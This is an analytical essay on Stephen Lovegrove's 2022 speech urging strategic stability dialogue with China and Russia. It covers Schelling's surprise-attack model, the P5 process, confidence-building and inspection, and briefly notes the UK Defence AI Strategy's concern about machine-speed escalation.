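# Stephen Lovegrove's case for strategic stability dialogue with China and Russia, and its bearing on military AI

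## Background: Lovegrove's office, strategic stability and the five-power nuclear talks

On 27 July 2022, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then the United Kingdom's National Security Adviser, gave a speech in Washington on the danger of nuclear war. He argued that the safeguards that kept the Cold War from turning nuclear had decayed, and that Western governments should rebuild dialogue with Russia and China while strengthening deterrence. He mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) once, as a tool for checking whether states keep arms control agreements. Other people have applied his reasoning to the dangers of military AI.

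Lovegrove was a civil servant. He was permanent secretary at the Ministry of Defence, its most senior official, from April 2016 to March 2021, and then served as National Security Adviser until September 2022, leaving office seven weeks after he gave the speech. As adviser he oversaw Britain's security, defence and intelligence capabilities on the prime minister's behalf, according to Columbia SIPA's profile *Sir Stephen Lovegrove*, and ran the national response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Because an official in that job presents the government's position, the speech is better evidence of what the British government thought in mid-2022 than of his own convictions.

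### Strategic stability and the fear of being struck first

Strategic stability, the speech's central idea, is a balance in which no nuclear power gains by striking first, so the risk of nuclear war is low. Lovegrove credited the idea to the strategists of the 1950s and 1960s, according to *The Future of Arms Control, Strategic Stability, and the Global Order*, the transcript from CSIS, the Washington think tank that hosted him. The first he named was the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted.

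The paper, which became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks *he* is about to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first in self-defence.

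Schelling then gave a numerical example in which two states each value peace at 1. A state that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5; if both attack at once, each gets 0. Peace is the best result for both, and they will keep it if each is sure the other won't attack. Schelling then added a known chance that each side will attack anyway, because its leaders are irrational or want war more than anyone supposed, or because somebody launches by mistake.

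If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 to each state, which is the chance that neither attacks (0.8 × 0.8), because the two kinds of one-sided attack cancel out. Attacking is worth only 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack, although each would still prefer peace to anything it could win by war.

The tipping point in this example is 50 per cent, or more generally one minus the value of a successful surprise attack. If only one state has an 80 per cent chance of attacking, its rival still strikes in self-defence, and the first state, foreseeing this, strikes too. In this model, the two sides' fears do not alter either side's choice below the threshold and make war certain above it, rather than gradually reinforcing each other. Schelling got something closer to a gradual spiral only from a second model,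 in which each side keeps adjusting the sensitivity of its warning system to the other's. He also noticed there that any agreement would be difficult because a government may be able to see its rival's radar, but not how long the rival's leaders will wait to be sure before they act on it.

The payoffs are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The model is useful because it separates how likely a government's rival thinks an attack is from how much anyone would gain from surprise, and the government can change both. If surprise worked only one time in five, the expected prize in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the tipping point would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. So a state can make itself safer by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying for a better warning system on the other side. Schelling considered a nuclear balance stable only when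 neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate with a first strike. This is the case for putting missiles in submarines, where an enemy cannot easily find them.

Critics have long complained that this makes war look like a technical accident, when states fight over politics and force postures are rarely decisive. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, accepted the point about politics but denied that it damages the concept. He argued that once a dispute of any kind has brought two nuclear powers close to war, the fear of being struck first can make war more likely. No state has ever used nuclear weapons out of that fear, but several have moved their forces because of it, including in two episodes that passed without war. In October 1969 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he believed a Soviet attack was imminent.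 In August 1978 the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases, and then dispersed the aircraft, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to its east coast.

American, Russian and Chinese views of what "strategic stability" means differ, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who wants a dialogue on it. Acton found that American officials mostly use the term narrowly, for the absence of reasons to strike first or to build up a nuclear force. Russian officials use it more broadly, to cover missile defence, conventional forces and attempts to destabilise individual states. Many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and so doubt that it applies at all between China and a stronger United States. Acton was writing in 2013, but Lovegrove proposed to talk to these same governments.

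### Deterrence, arms control and the milder measures

Lovegrove named deterrence and arms control as the two components of strategic stability. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its gains, or by making the attack likely to fail. Arms control means agreed limits, legally binding or not, on weapons or on how states use them. It need not be a step towards disarmament, though people often assume it is. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization*, pointed out that measures against surprise attack presuppose deterrence and are meant to make it safer. They may leave both sides with as many weapons as before.

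Risk reduction measures, such as hotlines and launch notifications, make unintended war less likely without limiting arsenals. Confidence-building measures are exchanges of information or access that help one state read another's intentions correctly.

Suppose a state wants to test a long-range missile. An arms control treaty might cap the number of such missiles it can own. A risk reduction agreement would have it announce the launch in advance, so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack. It might also invite foreign officers to watch, or explain what the missile is for, as a confidence-building measure. A rival can deter an attack without any agreement by keeping enough submarines at sea to make one suicidal. These categories overlap, since announcing a launch also builds some confidence.

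Deterrence and stability can also conflict. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recalled that during the Berlin crisis of 1961 Schelling himself sent President Kennedy a memo that treated nuclear strikes as a way to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk. A state that wants to protect distant allies has a reason to look a little dangerous, but it has to look less dangerous to reassure an adversary. A policy of renewing both deterrence and arms control has to accept this conflict.

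### The NPT bargain

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency on their civil nuclear work. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and under Article VI every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. That duty falls most heavily on the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and many non-nuclear states think the five have not kept this promise. In *The Potential of the P5 Process*, Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state, agreed that all five were "studiously ignoring" the obligation. He thought the resulting loss of faith drove the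 creation of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a rival treaty that came into force in January 2021 and that all five oppose.

### Britain and the P5 process

Britain proposed the P5 process, the regular consultations on nuclear matters among the five recognised nuclear powers. Des Browne, then Defence Secretary, made the proposal on 5 February 2008 to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, and remarked that defence ministers rarely addressed it. In *Laying the Foundations for Multilateral Disarmament* (Browne, 2008), he argued that if the nuclear powers showed no visible progress, other states would use this as an excuse for their own intransigence.

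Lovegrove's offer was quite narrow. Britain would host a technical meeting of the five countries' nuclear laboratories on verification, which means how an outsider could confirm, without learning how to build a warhead, that a state had dismantled one.

The next meeting, in London on 3 and 4 September 2009, was much broader. The five discussed their nuclear doctrines (a state's rules for when and how it would use its weapons), their definitions of nuclear terms and how to respond to a nuclear accident, as well as verification. The official statements collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) record ten such conferences up to December 2021. Britain hosted three of them, in 2009, 2015 and 2020. The senior British delegate at the 2019 Beijing conference came from the Foreign Office rather than Lovegrove's Ministry of Defence.

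The most tangible product of the talks is a glossary. The five powers set up a working group for it in 2011, led by China, and planned the first edition for the 2015 NPT review conference. They endorsed a second edition in Paris in December 2021. A glossary is a modest result for ten years of work, but it is less trivial than it sounds, because these governments disagree about what strategic stability is.

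The P5 process is a forum for consultation rather than negotiation, and none of its ten conferences produced a limit on any weapon. Countryman said it aimed to help the five understand one another's doctrines, reassure the other NPT members, and lay the groundwork for the negotiations that Article VI requires. Some non-nuclear states have called it a cartel. The process runs by consensus, so any member can stall over the date, venue or agenda. The five held no formal conference between September 2016 and January 2019, although France had planned one for 2017.

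### The joint statement of 3 January 2022

The Paris meeting of December 2021 led to the best-known text of the process, five short paragraphs that the UK Government published as *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*.

In the opening sentence of their joint statement, the leaders of the five powers called the avoidance of war between nuclear-weapon states and the reduction of strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". The wording covers both conventional and nuclear war between those states, but not an attack by one of them on a country without nuclear weapons.

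The five powers' joint statement also affirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Gittings (2022) recounts in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed those words in Geneva in 1985, and that Biden and Putin revived them in June 2021. All five powers had never before affirmed them together, so Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, welcomed the text as a foundation and asked for concrete steps to follow. Britain and France had been reluctant. A European Leadership Network commentary quoted by Gittings reports two conflicting private objections from London and Paris, that the sentence would change nothing and that it would create pressure to change too much.

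In the same paragraph, the leaders qualified the line by adding that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. They did not rule out using nuclear weapons first. Gittings saw a contradiction, since a threat to do what must never happen is either a bluff or sincere. A defender of deterrence would answer that the threat exists so that nobody ever has to carry it out.

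In the third paragraph, the five states promised to preserve and comply with existing arms control agreements, and repeated their Article VI obligation. The wording is slightly stronger than what their foreign ministers said in March 2020, because it restores the treaty's phrase about ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". In the fourth, each state said it intends to strengthen its *national* measures against unauthorised or unintended use. All five also reaffirmed that they do not target their weapons at one another or at any other state, but they offered no way to check this.

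In the last paragraph, the leaders express a "desire" to work with all states towards conditions that favour disarmament. They "intend" to keep seeking diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontations, increase mutual understanding and prevent an arms race, and they are "resolved to pursue constructive dialogue". The paragraph states only intentions and specifies no meeting, date or subject.

The leaders did not mention human control over nuclear use, AI, cyber weapons, space systems or any other new technology. A reader could stretch "unintended use" to cover a launch triggered by a faulty machine, but that would be an inference. The leaders also did not agree on numerical limits, verification or a procedure for consulting in a crisis. The statement has no means of enforcement. Its one explicit treaty obligation, Article VI, already bound all five states, and a government that ignored the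 rest would face only criticism.

The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states that presses for disarmament, replied on 25 January. It called the statement a necessary effort but complained that all five nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals. It rejected any suggestion that Article VI should wait for a better security environment, and warned that risk reduction with no link to disarmament feeds the illusion that the world can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely.

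Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, about seven weeks after Putin had joined the other four leaders in the statement. The invasion was plainly a military confrontation, though not the war between nuclear powers that the leaders had promised to avoid, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Putin soon announced that he had put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. Lovegrove judged in July that Moscow had not matched its nuclear rhetoric with activity on the ground. By then the war had passed its 150th day, and senior-level contact among the five had all but stopped. The NPT review conference, which the pandemic had delayed from January, was due to open in New York in August.

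## What Lovegrove argued in July 2022

Lovegrove spoke five days before the review conference opened. According to the CSIS transcript he began with Ukraine, and called the war one sign of a wider contest over what will replace the post-Cold War order. The argument that followed has four premises:

1. New technology and new forms of conflict have opened more routes by which a crisis could become a nuclear war.
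2. Western governments no longer understand how Moscow and Beijing would use their weapons.
3. Many of the old arms control agreements have collapsed, and the survivors leave gaps.
4. The major powers will not agree on new binding treaties any time soon.

Lovegrove concluded that the West should renew deterrence and arms control together, and that arms control should begin with risk reduction, which can start without a treaty. Binding agreements remained his long-term goal. He gave little evidence for his premises, as one would expect in a short speech, and some of them need qualifying.

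### Escalation ladders and wormholes

Lovegrove used two metaphors to explain why he thought the routes to war had multiplied. The first was the escalation ladder, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965 as having 44 rungs between a low-level crisis and all-out nuclear war. States climb it one rung at a time, so each side can see where it stands and decide whether to go on. Lovegrove said that governments thought in these terms during the Cold War but are now more likely to face "escalation wormholes", sudden failures of deterrence that turn a minor conflict directly into a strategic one.

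Lovegrove credited the wormhole idea to Rebecca Hersman and Heather Williams, the former and then-current directors of CSIS's nuclear project. Hersman wrote *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (Hersman, 2020) alone, and Williams read a draft. The article describes three ways a wormhole might open.

One is disinformation. In February 2019, after a bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, India and Pakistan attacked each other from the air while false stories about the crisis reached millions of people. Even after American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing, India still claimed to have shot one down. Each government could tell its public that it had won. This may have helped to end the crisis, but Hersman feared that such a peace would not last.

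Shared equipment can also cause confusion. Cold War states mostly kept their nuclear warning systems separate from the ones they used on the battlefield, so they had little reason to attack an early-warning satellite unless they were starting a nuclear war. Now the same satellites and radars often do both jobs, and a state that blinds them to win a conventional battle may look as if it is preparing a nuclear strike. Missiles such as China's DF-26, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, cause similar confusion.

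Finally, Hersman worried about smaller nuclear powers. They may take more risks if they expect a great power to rescue them, as the United States did when it helped end the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. A country too small to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate also has a strong reason to strike first.

The point about shared equipment gives Lovegrove the most support, because it rests on the same fear of surprise attack that Schelling modelled, which can arise even when nobody is irrational or deceived. The argument about disinformation is more speculative. Hersman put much of it as a series of "what if" questions, and the 2019 crisis stopped well short of nuclear use. She was also less sure than Lovegrove about the past, and doubted whether a predictable escalation ladder had ever existed. If it had not, the present is no safer, but it differs less from the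 Cold War than he suggested.

### Opaque doctrine and broken treaties

Lovegrove said that NATO and the Soviet Union had reached a shared understanding of doctrine, and that doctrine in Moscow and Beijing is now opaque. "Opaque" is a slightly odd word, since both governments publish some doctrine. Williams and Adamopoulos, in CSIS's *Arms Control after Ukraine*, quoted the Russian policy in force in 2022, which allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put the state's existence in jeopardy. China declares that it will never use nuclear weapons first.

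Outsiders cannot tell how either government would apply its rule under pressure. Putin alone would decide what counts as a threat to the state's existence. Some analysts Hersman cited think that Beijing might use nuclear weapons if it interpreted a conventional American strike as an attack on its nuclear forces. Publishing more documents would not settle such questions, so this premise does support Lovegrove's call for dialogue.

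Lovegrove's account of the treaties was one-sided. He said three had collapsed because of Russian violations: the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons; the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles; and Open Skies, which let members fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Russia did suspend the first in 2007 and violate the second. But he left out that the United States quit Open Skies before Russia did, an omission a Russian listener would have noticed. His version is still arguable, because Washington blamed Russian breaches for its decision to leave.

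He called the NPT and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons vital, but thought the surviving agreements were suited to a world that no longer exists. In his view, they do not cover some dangerous new technologies and often depend on officials being able to distinguish civilian uses from military ones. Most date from a period of competition between two blocs. Governments cannot update their lists of controlled goods as fast as the technology changes, and disinformation can corrupt the evidence the agreements rely on. He dismissed the newer treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, saying it does not address the obstacles to disarmament.

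### Integrated arms control

Lovegrove's remedy was "integrated arms control", meaning arms control that spans several domains, technologies and kinds of actor. He presented it as the next step in British and American thinking and credited no one for the name, but his hosts had already published a study under that name on 25 January 2022. In *Integrated Arms Control in an Era of Strategic Competition*, Hersman, Claeys and Williams (2022) asked whether arms control could keep pace with changes in technology and in relations between the powers. The Pentagon funded the study.

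Hersman and colleagues wanted to reconnect arms control with deterrence, open it to new participants and to formats other than treaties, and prepare it for a time when states no longer control verification. Lovegrove adopted their name for it, the link with deterrence and the wider range of participants. The four categories of weapons and the four working principles seem to be his own, or his officials'.

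Britain and the United States were already pursuing what they called integrated deterrence, which combines diplomatic, economic and military pressure, tailors it to each adversary, and coordinates it with allies. Lovegrove also wanted more deterrence by denial, which here means giving vulnerable countries the means to defend themselves. He recognised that arming more countries spreads weapons, so he argued that stronger deterrence creates a need for arms control and cannot replace it.

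He sorted the weapons that worried him by who can get them:

| Category | His examples | His concern |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that are easy to acquire | Cyber weapons, simple drones, small arms, chemical and biological weapons | They may interact unpredictably with competition between major powers |
| Weapons that only the strongest states can develop | Cyber weapons again, space-based systems, genetic weapons, nuclear-powered cruise missiles, directed-energy weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles | They could upset the strategic balance |
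| Traditional nuclear weapons in new hands | Programmes in "rogue states" | Neighbouring countries may rush to follow |
| New nuclear systems in existing nuclear states | China's modernisation programme | Governments build them into war plans and use them to coerce others |

Weapons can become easier to acquire over time. Lovegrove cited an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that three states had dedicated land-attack cruise missiles in 2001. By 2022 at least 23 states and one non-state group had them.

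His first principle was to regulate behaviour. He thought rivals would agree more easily on conduct than on limits for individual weapons systems. His best example was the American promise, made earlier in 2022, not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. The United States did not have to scrap any missiles, and other countries can check whether it keeps the promise because such a test leaves debris in orbit. He did not rule out limits on weapons themselves, and pointed out that Britain had supported the extension of New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces.

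Cyber operations are a harder case because it is often difficult to prove who broke a rule. Lovegrove mentioned the British attorney general's proposal for an international congress on peacetime cyber operations that might be unlawful, such as disrupting supplies of essential medicines or vaccines. Williams later developed the general approach with Ulrich Kühn. They proposed "behavioral arms control" with China, meaning informal measures aimed at the actions that lead to escalation rather than at the weapons.

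The second principle was to widen the conversation beyond the major powers and their allies, and beyond governments, to the companies and engineers who understand new technologies and help to set standards for them. Lovegrove gave no worked example of this, and it is the vaguest part of the plan. He accepted that some talks should stay small, but did not say which.

Lovegrove then argued for dialogue. He said that Cold War negotiations had taught each side about the other's doctrine and capabilities, which made both more confident that they would not "miscalculate our way into nuclear war". He thought the West lacked the same foundations with others who might threaten it in future, "particularly with China". Dialogue might eventually lead to binding agreements, but he valued it even if it did not. He also expected better information to help Western governments call out states that break the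 rules, so he did not present dialogue as a concession.

Lovegrove's last principle was to renew confidence-building measures early. One routine example he gave was the yearly report on military spending that governments can make to the United Nations. He also described a measure that failed. When British officials asked about the Russian forces gathering on Ukraine's border, Moscow assured them it was only an exercise. "We didn't believe it, and we were right not to do so," Lovegrove said, but he wanted to get back to a point where such assurances have some value.

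He then said that confidence-building should be able to progress whatever the wider political situation, because every state gains from it. But in the story he had just told, Russia gave a false reassurance because it meant to invade, and a state planning an invasion gains when others misread its intentions. A few months later, Williams and Adamopoulos made the same point more generally, writing that most existing tools guard against accident and misperception, while Russia was escalating on purpose.

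Lovegrove's appeal to history was also weak. He claimed that some of the greatest breakthroughs in arms control came when tension between the West and the Soviet Union was at its peak, and cited the founding of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe as an example. But that body grew out of the Helsinki agreement of 1975, which was reached during the détente of the 1970s, when tension had eased.

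### Different requests to China and Russia

Lovegrove asked different things of China and Russia. On China, he said Britain strongly supported the talks President Biden had proposed, which he called an important step. He was blunt about the obstacles, complaining about the speed of China's nuclear and conventional build-up and its "disdain" for arms control agreements. He did not suggest an agenda for the talks or a role for Britain in them.

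Lovegrove said Britain would use the review conference to press Russia to respect its NPT obligations "in both deed and word", and that the existing European confidence-building arrangements needed new energy. He wanted Russia, like Iran and everyone else, to take a full part in the multilateral discussions in New York. But he proposed no new bilateral channel with Russia, either British or American, and did not explain why. Williams and Adamopoulos suggested one possible reason: allies in Eastern Europe might see any overture to Moscow as a concession or a sign of weakening support.

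Lovegrove did offer Russia some reassurance in the discussion that followed with Seth Jones of CSIS, saying that nobody in the West had ever put Russia's sovereignty in question. He praised Biden's restraint in the face of Russian nuclear rhetoric, and said that Western governments should keep their communications "measured, predictable, and sensible" to avoid miscalculation. He combined this reassurance with the other half of his policy, applauding German and Japanese commitments on defence in the same answer.

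### Britain's own warheads

Jones also asked about Britain's nuclear stockpile, an awkward subject for someone about to speak to a disarmament conference about responsibility. The Integrated Review, the government's March 2021 statement of security policy, had set a ceiling of 260 warheads, 44 per cent above the 180 Britain had previously planned to reach by the mid-2020s. The actual number of warheads could be lower than the ceiling. Britain's disarmament ambassador had written in a blog post for the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO, 2021) that the changes were fully compatible with the NPT.

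Lovegrove defended the increase as very small. He said that Britain remained committed to Article VI, had only one means of delivering its warheads, and held the smallest stockpile of the avowed nuclear nations. The last claim is true of the five NPT nuclear powers, but not if India and Pakistan are included. He added that British policy had always been to keep the minimum credible deterrent, and that the government had concluded after two years of work that the minimum was now slightly higher.

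This answer is coherent, since the force a country needs depends on what its adversaries can do. But Lovegrove did not say what had changed, and any nuclear power could use the same reasoning. China, which he had just criticised for expanding its arsenal, could say that better American missile defences have raised its own minimum. The Integrated Review had also ended Britain's practice of publishing figures for its operational warheads. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that trust grows when states are open about their military capabilities and plans.

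### One sentence on AI

Lovegrove mentioned AI once, near the end of his prepared speech. He said that Britain's Defence AI Strategy set an ambition for AI to play a key role in counter-proliferation and arms control, including verification and enforcement. His lists of dangerous weapons did not include AI, and neither he nor Jones mentioned it in the discussion. He referred to "dangerous new and emerging technologies" that existing agreements fail to cover, which could include AI, though he did not say so.

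Lovegrove's description of the strategy was accurate but incomplete. The UK government's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2022, proposed to use AI to identify proliferation risks, improve reporting, strengthen enforcement and verify potential concerns more quickly. But the same chapter also discusses the dangers of AI at length. Defence officials warned that automated forces might behave in unexpected ways and at increasing speed, and that less human involvement could set off spirals of escalation. They also thought that AI in strategic systems might encourage "machine-speed escalation", although they acknowledged that better modelling could make miscalculation less likely.

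The strategy proposed much the same response to military AI as Lovegrove did to nuclear danger. It promised to develop codes of conduct and confidence-building measures with allies, and described engaging potential adversaries as critical too. The British government had therefore connected dialogue with the risks of military AI about six weeks before he spoke, so the strategy, rather than the speech, is the source to cite for the official British position on that connection.

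We can only guess why Lovegrove left AI out. The officials who wrote the strategy called it an enabling technology that is "not itself a threat", and perhaps Lovegrove, who was listing weapons, saw it the same way. He did have a prompt to include it, because Hersman had repeatedly named AI in the article from which he took the idea of wormholes, both as a tool for targeting disinformation and as part of faster surveillance.

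Lovegrove had not treated AI as a danger in his earlier speech at a London think tank either. In *Sir Stephen Lovegrove speech at the Council on Geostrategy* (2021), he mentioned AI only as a technology on which Britain would work with Australia and the United States under AUKUS, their new defence partnership, and he made no proposals on arms control. The Washington speech remains his only well-known statement on that subject.

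### Press reports and later policy

Newspapers made the speech sound more urgent than it was, and more evenly aimed at China and Russia. Bray's *UK national security adviser warns of risk of miscalculating into nuclear war*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported a warning that the West must communicate better with both countries or risk nuclear war. Lovegrove had compared the present unfavourably with the Cold War and had singled out China. Other reports described a loss of "backdoor channels", a phrase Lovegrove did not use. He spoke of "channels for dialogue" and did not mention secret ones.

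Sengupta (2022) instead led his *Independent* article, *World entering 'dangerous new age' amid rapid spread of lethal weapons*, with the spread of weapons to states and armed groups, which is closer to the emphasis of the speech. But he applied Lovegrove's phrase "daunting prospect" to China's nuclear modernisation and combative stance, whereas Lovegrove had used it for all four categories of weapons combined.

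The Guardian (2022) responded the next day with an editorial headed "dialogue or destruction". The editorial, published while the Conservative Party was choosing a new prime minister, called Lovegrove's words thoughtful and told his bosses to listen. Neither the Russian nor the Chinese government is known to have responded officially to the speech.

The government already largely agreed with Lovegrove on the principle. The FCDO post of March 2021 had listed reducing strategic risks and promoting dialogue among the new elements of British nuclear policy. After he left office, the government kept both halves of his argument. In the *Integrated Review Refresh* (2023), ministers set an aspiration to spend 2.5 per cent of national income on defence, promised to support efforts to renew arms control, and argued, much as he had, that clear routes for de-escalation matter most when tensions are highest.

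James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, put the policy more plainly at a dinner in London that April. Cleverly (2023) said that Britain should talk to its competitors "and do so often", but also that diplomacy without leverage is just words. He described cyberspace and outer space as the new frontier of arms control, where he wanted Britain and its partners to establish global norms, and did not mention AI.

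## How dialogue is meant to prevent miscalculation, and what the record shows

Lovegrove said that Cold War talks had made both sides more confident that they would not enter a nuclear war by mistake. The talks included officials explaining their doctrine to each other in calm periods, quick contact between leaders in a crisis, and advance notice of military activities, which the other side was sometimes allowed to check. Each kind of contact supplied different information and could fail in a different way.

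### Exchanges on doctrine

In a doctrinal exchange, each government describes when it would use nuclear weapons and what it finds threatening in the other's forces. Ideally, each can then better predict how the other would react to its moves.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Washington and Moscow began in 1969, are the best-known case of such dialogue. Two years earlier the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if the Soviet Union built missile defences, the United States would build more missiles to get through them. Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defending people could be dangerous. But in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences on much the same logic. It is hard to say how far McNamara's argument persuaded Soviet leaders, who also had reason to fear losing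 a race against better American technology.

The talks spread information, even within the Soviet delegation. American negotiators described Soviet weapons in such detail that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, asked one of them not to do so in front of his civilian colleagues.

A doctrinal exchange fails if the listeners do not believe what they hear, or if it is too general to be informative. Sahil Shah found both problems in the P5 process. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), he wrote that the five powers mostly give formal presentations, which do not test how the others interpret them, and that they have not discussed the growing gap between their declared doctrines and the forces they are building. He suggested that each state present its understanding of another's doctrine and let the other correct it. They could also work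 through a hypothetical crisis together. This would be more useful than more prepared statements, because a misunderstanding only becomes apparent when somebody states it.

### Crisis communication links

A crisis link carries urgent messages between governments that may have only hours to decide what to do. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials in Washington could not read one of Khrushchev's letters until nearly twelve hours after it was sent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teletype line, the "hotline", the following year.

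Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet Premier Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt. The hotline let Johnson quickly explain a move that Soviet commanders could have misread, although nobody can show that they would otherwise have responded with force.

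The United States and Russia also have Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which they agreed to create in 1987 to exchange notifications. Staff work there around the clock, and the European Leadership Network commentary reports that the two centres have never lost contact. Other pairs among the five powers have weaker arrangements, and no link connects all five.

A working hotline doesn't help if the other side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. A government may refuse to talk to show anger, or because it thinks a reliable safety net would encourage the other side to take more risks, and better equipment will not solve either problem.

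### Notification and inspection

States can give notice of large exercises as well as missile tests, and an inspection lets a rival check the notice against what is happening on the ground.

In the Stockholm Document of 1986, the United States, Canada and nearly all the states of Europe, including the Soviet Union, agreed to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead. They also agreed to accept a few short-notice inspections a year, with no right to refuse. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under these terms. Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors on its territory for decades, so the visit itself was an achievement. It also let NATO check whether a large Soviet force was where it was supposed to be and doing what Moscow had said.

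States can evade such rules by staying just below the threshold, or by claiming to. Russia declared 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise in 2017. The Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm agreement, would have required it to invite observers at 13,000. Several NATO governments thought the real number was much higher. An inspection's findings can also go out of date, since troops who came to train can later receive orders to attack.

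### "Just an exercise"

Russia's assurance about its forces near Ukraine, which Lovegrove said he had not believed, shows why the form of a message matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neighbour sees the build-up and puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. Out of 100 such build-ups, 20 would come before an attack and 80 would be exercises.

Suppose a neighbour of Russia sees a 20 per cent chance that a Russian military exercise is cover for an attack. Moscow says that it is only an exercise. It would say this if it were true, but also if it were planning an attack, because an attacker wants surprise. The neighbour therefore has no reason to change its estimate.

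Now suppose that the neighbour can send inspectors, who find no attack preparations in 90 per cent of exercises but in only 20 per cent of the cases where an attack is coming. They will report nothing alarming in 72 of the 80 exercises and before 4 of the 20 attacks. After a clean report, the chance of an attack is 4 in 76, or about 5 per cent. The same method gives the other results in this table:

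| What the neighbour learns | How often this happens in an exercise | How often it happens before an attack | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow says it is an exercise | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Inspectors find no attack preparations | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Inspectors find attack preparations | 10% | 80% | 67% |
| Inspectors find none, but attackers hide them well | 90% | 85% | 19% |
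| Moscow refuses an inspection | 10% | 50% | 56% |

The inspection is informative because it is hard for an attacker to pass. If attackers learn to hide their preparations, a clean report is almost as uninformative as the verbal assurance. A refusal is also informative if honest states rarely refuse. An inspection can raise fear as well as calm it, since one in three reports of attack preparations is still false and a frightened neighbour might act on it.

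The real events fit this pattern quite well. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the build-up, and Russia did not answer. American officials had already reported that Russia was moving blood supplies towards the border, which an army needs much more for a war than for an exercise. Western governments therefore judged Russia's intentions from evidence that Moscow could not easily have faked, and ignored what Moscow told them.

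Schelling's burglar has the same difficulty, since a man about to shoot would also say "I won't shoot". Two governments that want to avoid war would both gain from providing better evidence of their intentions, so they have a reason to agree on inspections. Dialogue can correct mistakes about intentions when both sides are honest, but it could not have done so in early 2022, because Russia was trying to mislead other governments and had no reason to provide better evidence.

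### The record since February 2022

The United States suspended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia within two days of the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain*. Military contacts resumed sooner. Austin spoke to the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, for an hour on 13 May 2022, and the two countries' most senior generals talked six days later, according to the Association's *U.S.-Russian Dialogue Remains Paused as Putin Wields Nuclear Threats*. In November, when fear of Russian nuclear use was high, the CIA director, William Burns, met Russia's foreign intelligence chief in Ankara and warned him of the consequences.

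The formal agreements did worse. Lovegrove had hoped to use the NPT review conference of August 2022 to press Russia, but Russia alone blocked agreement on a final document. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. China and the United States held arms control talks in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

The P5 process survived, though at a low level. Texts collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies show working-level meetings under Russian chairmanship in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July. China then took the chair and convened experts in Dubai on 4 December for what it called a candid discussion of doctrine. The meeting was timely because Russia had published a revised doctrine two weeks earlier that widened the declared conditions for nuclear use. Britain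 became chair in September 2025 and by December had held two meetings on doctrine, perceptions of risk and practical steps to reduce it.

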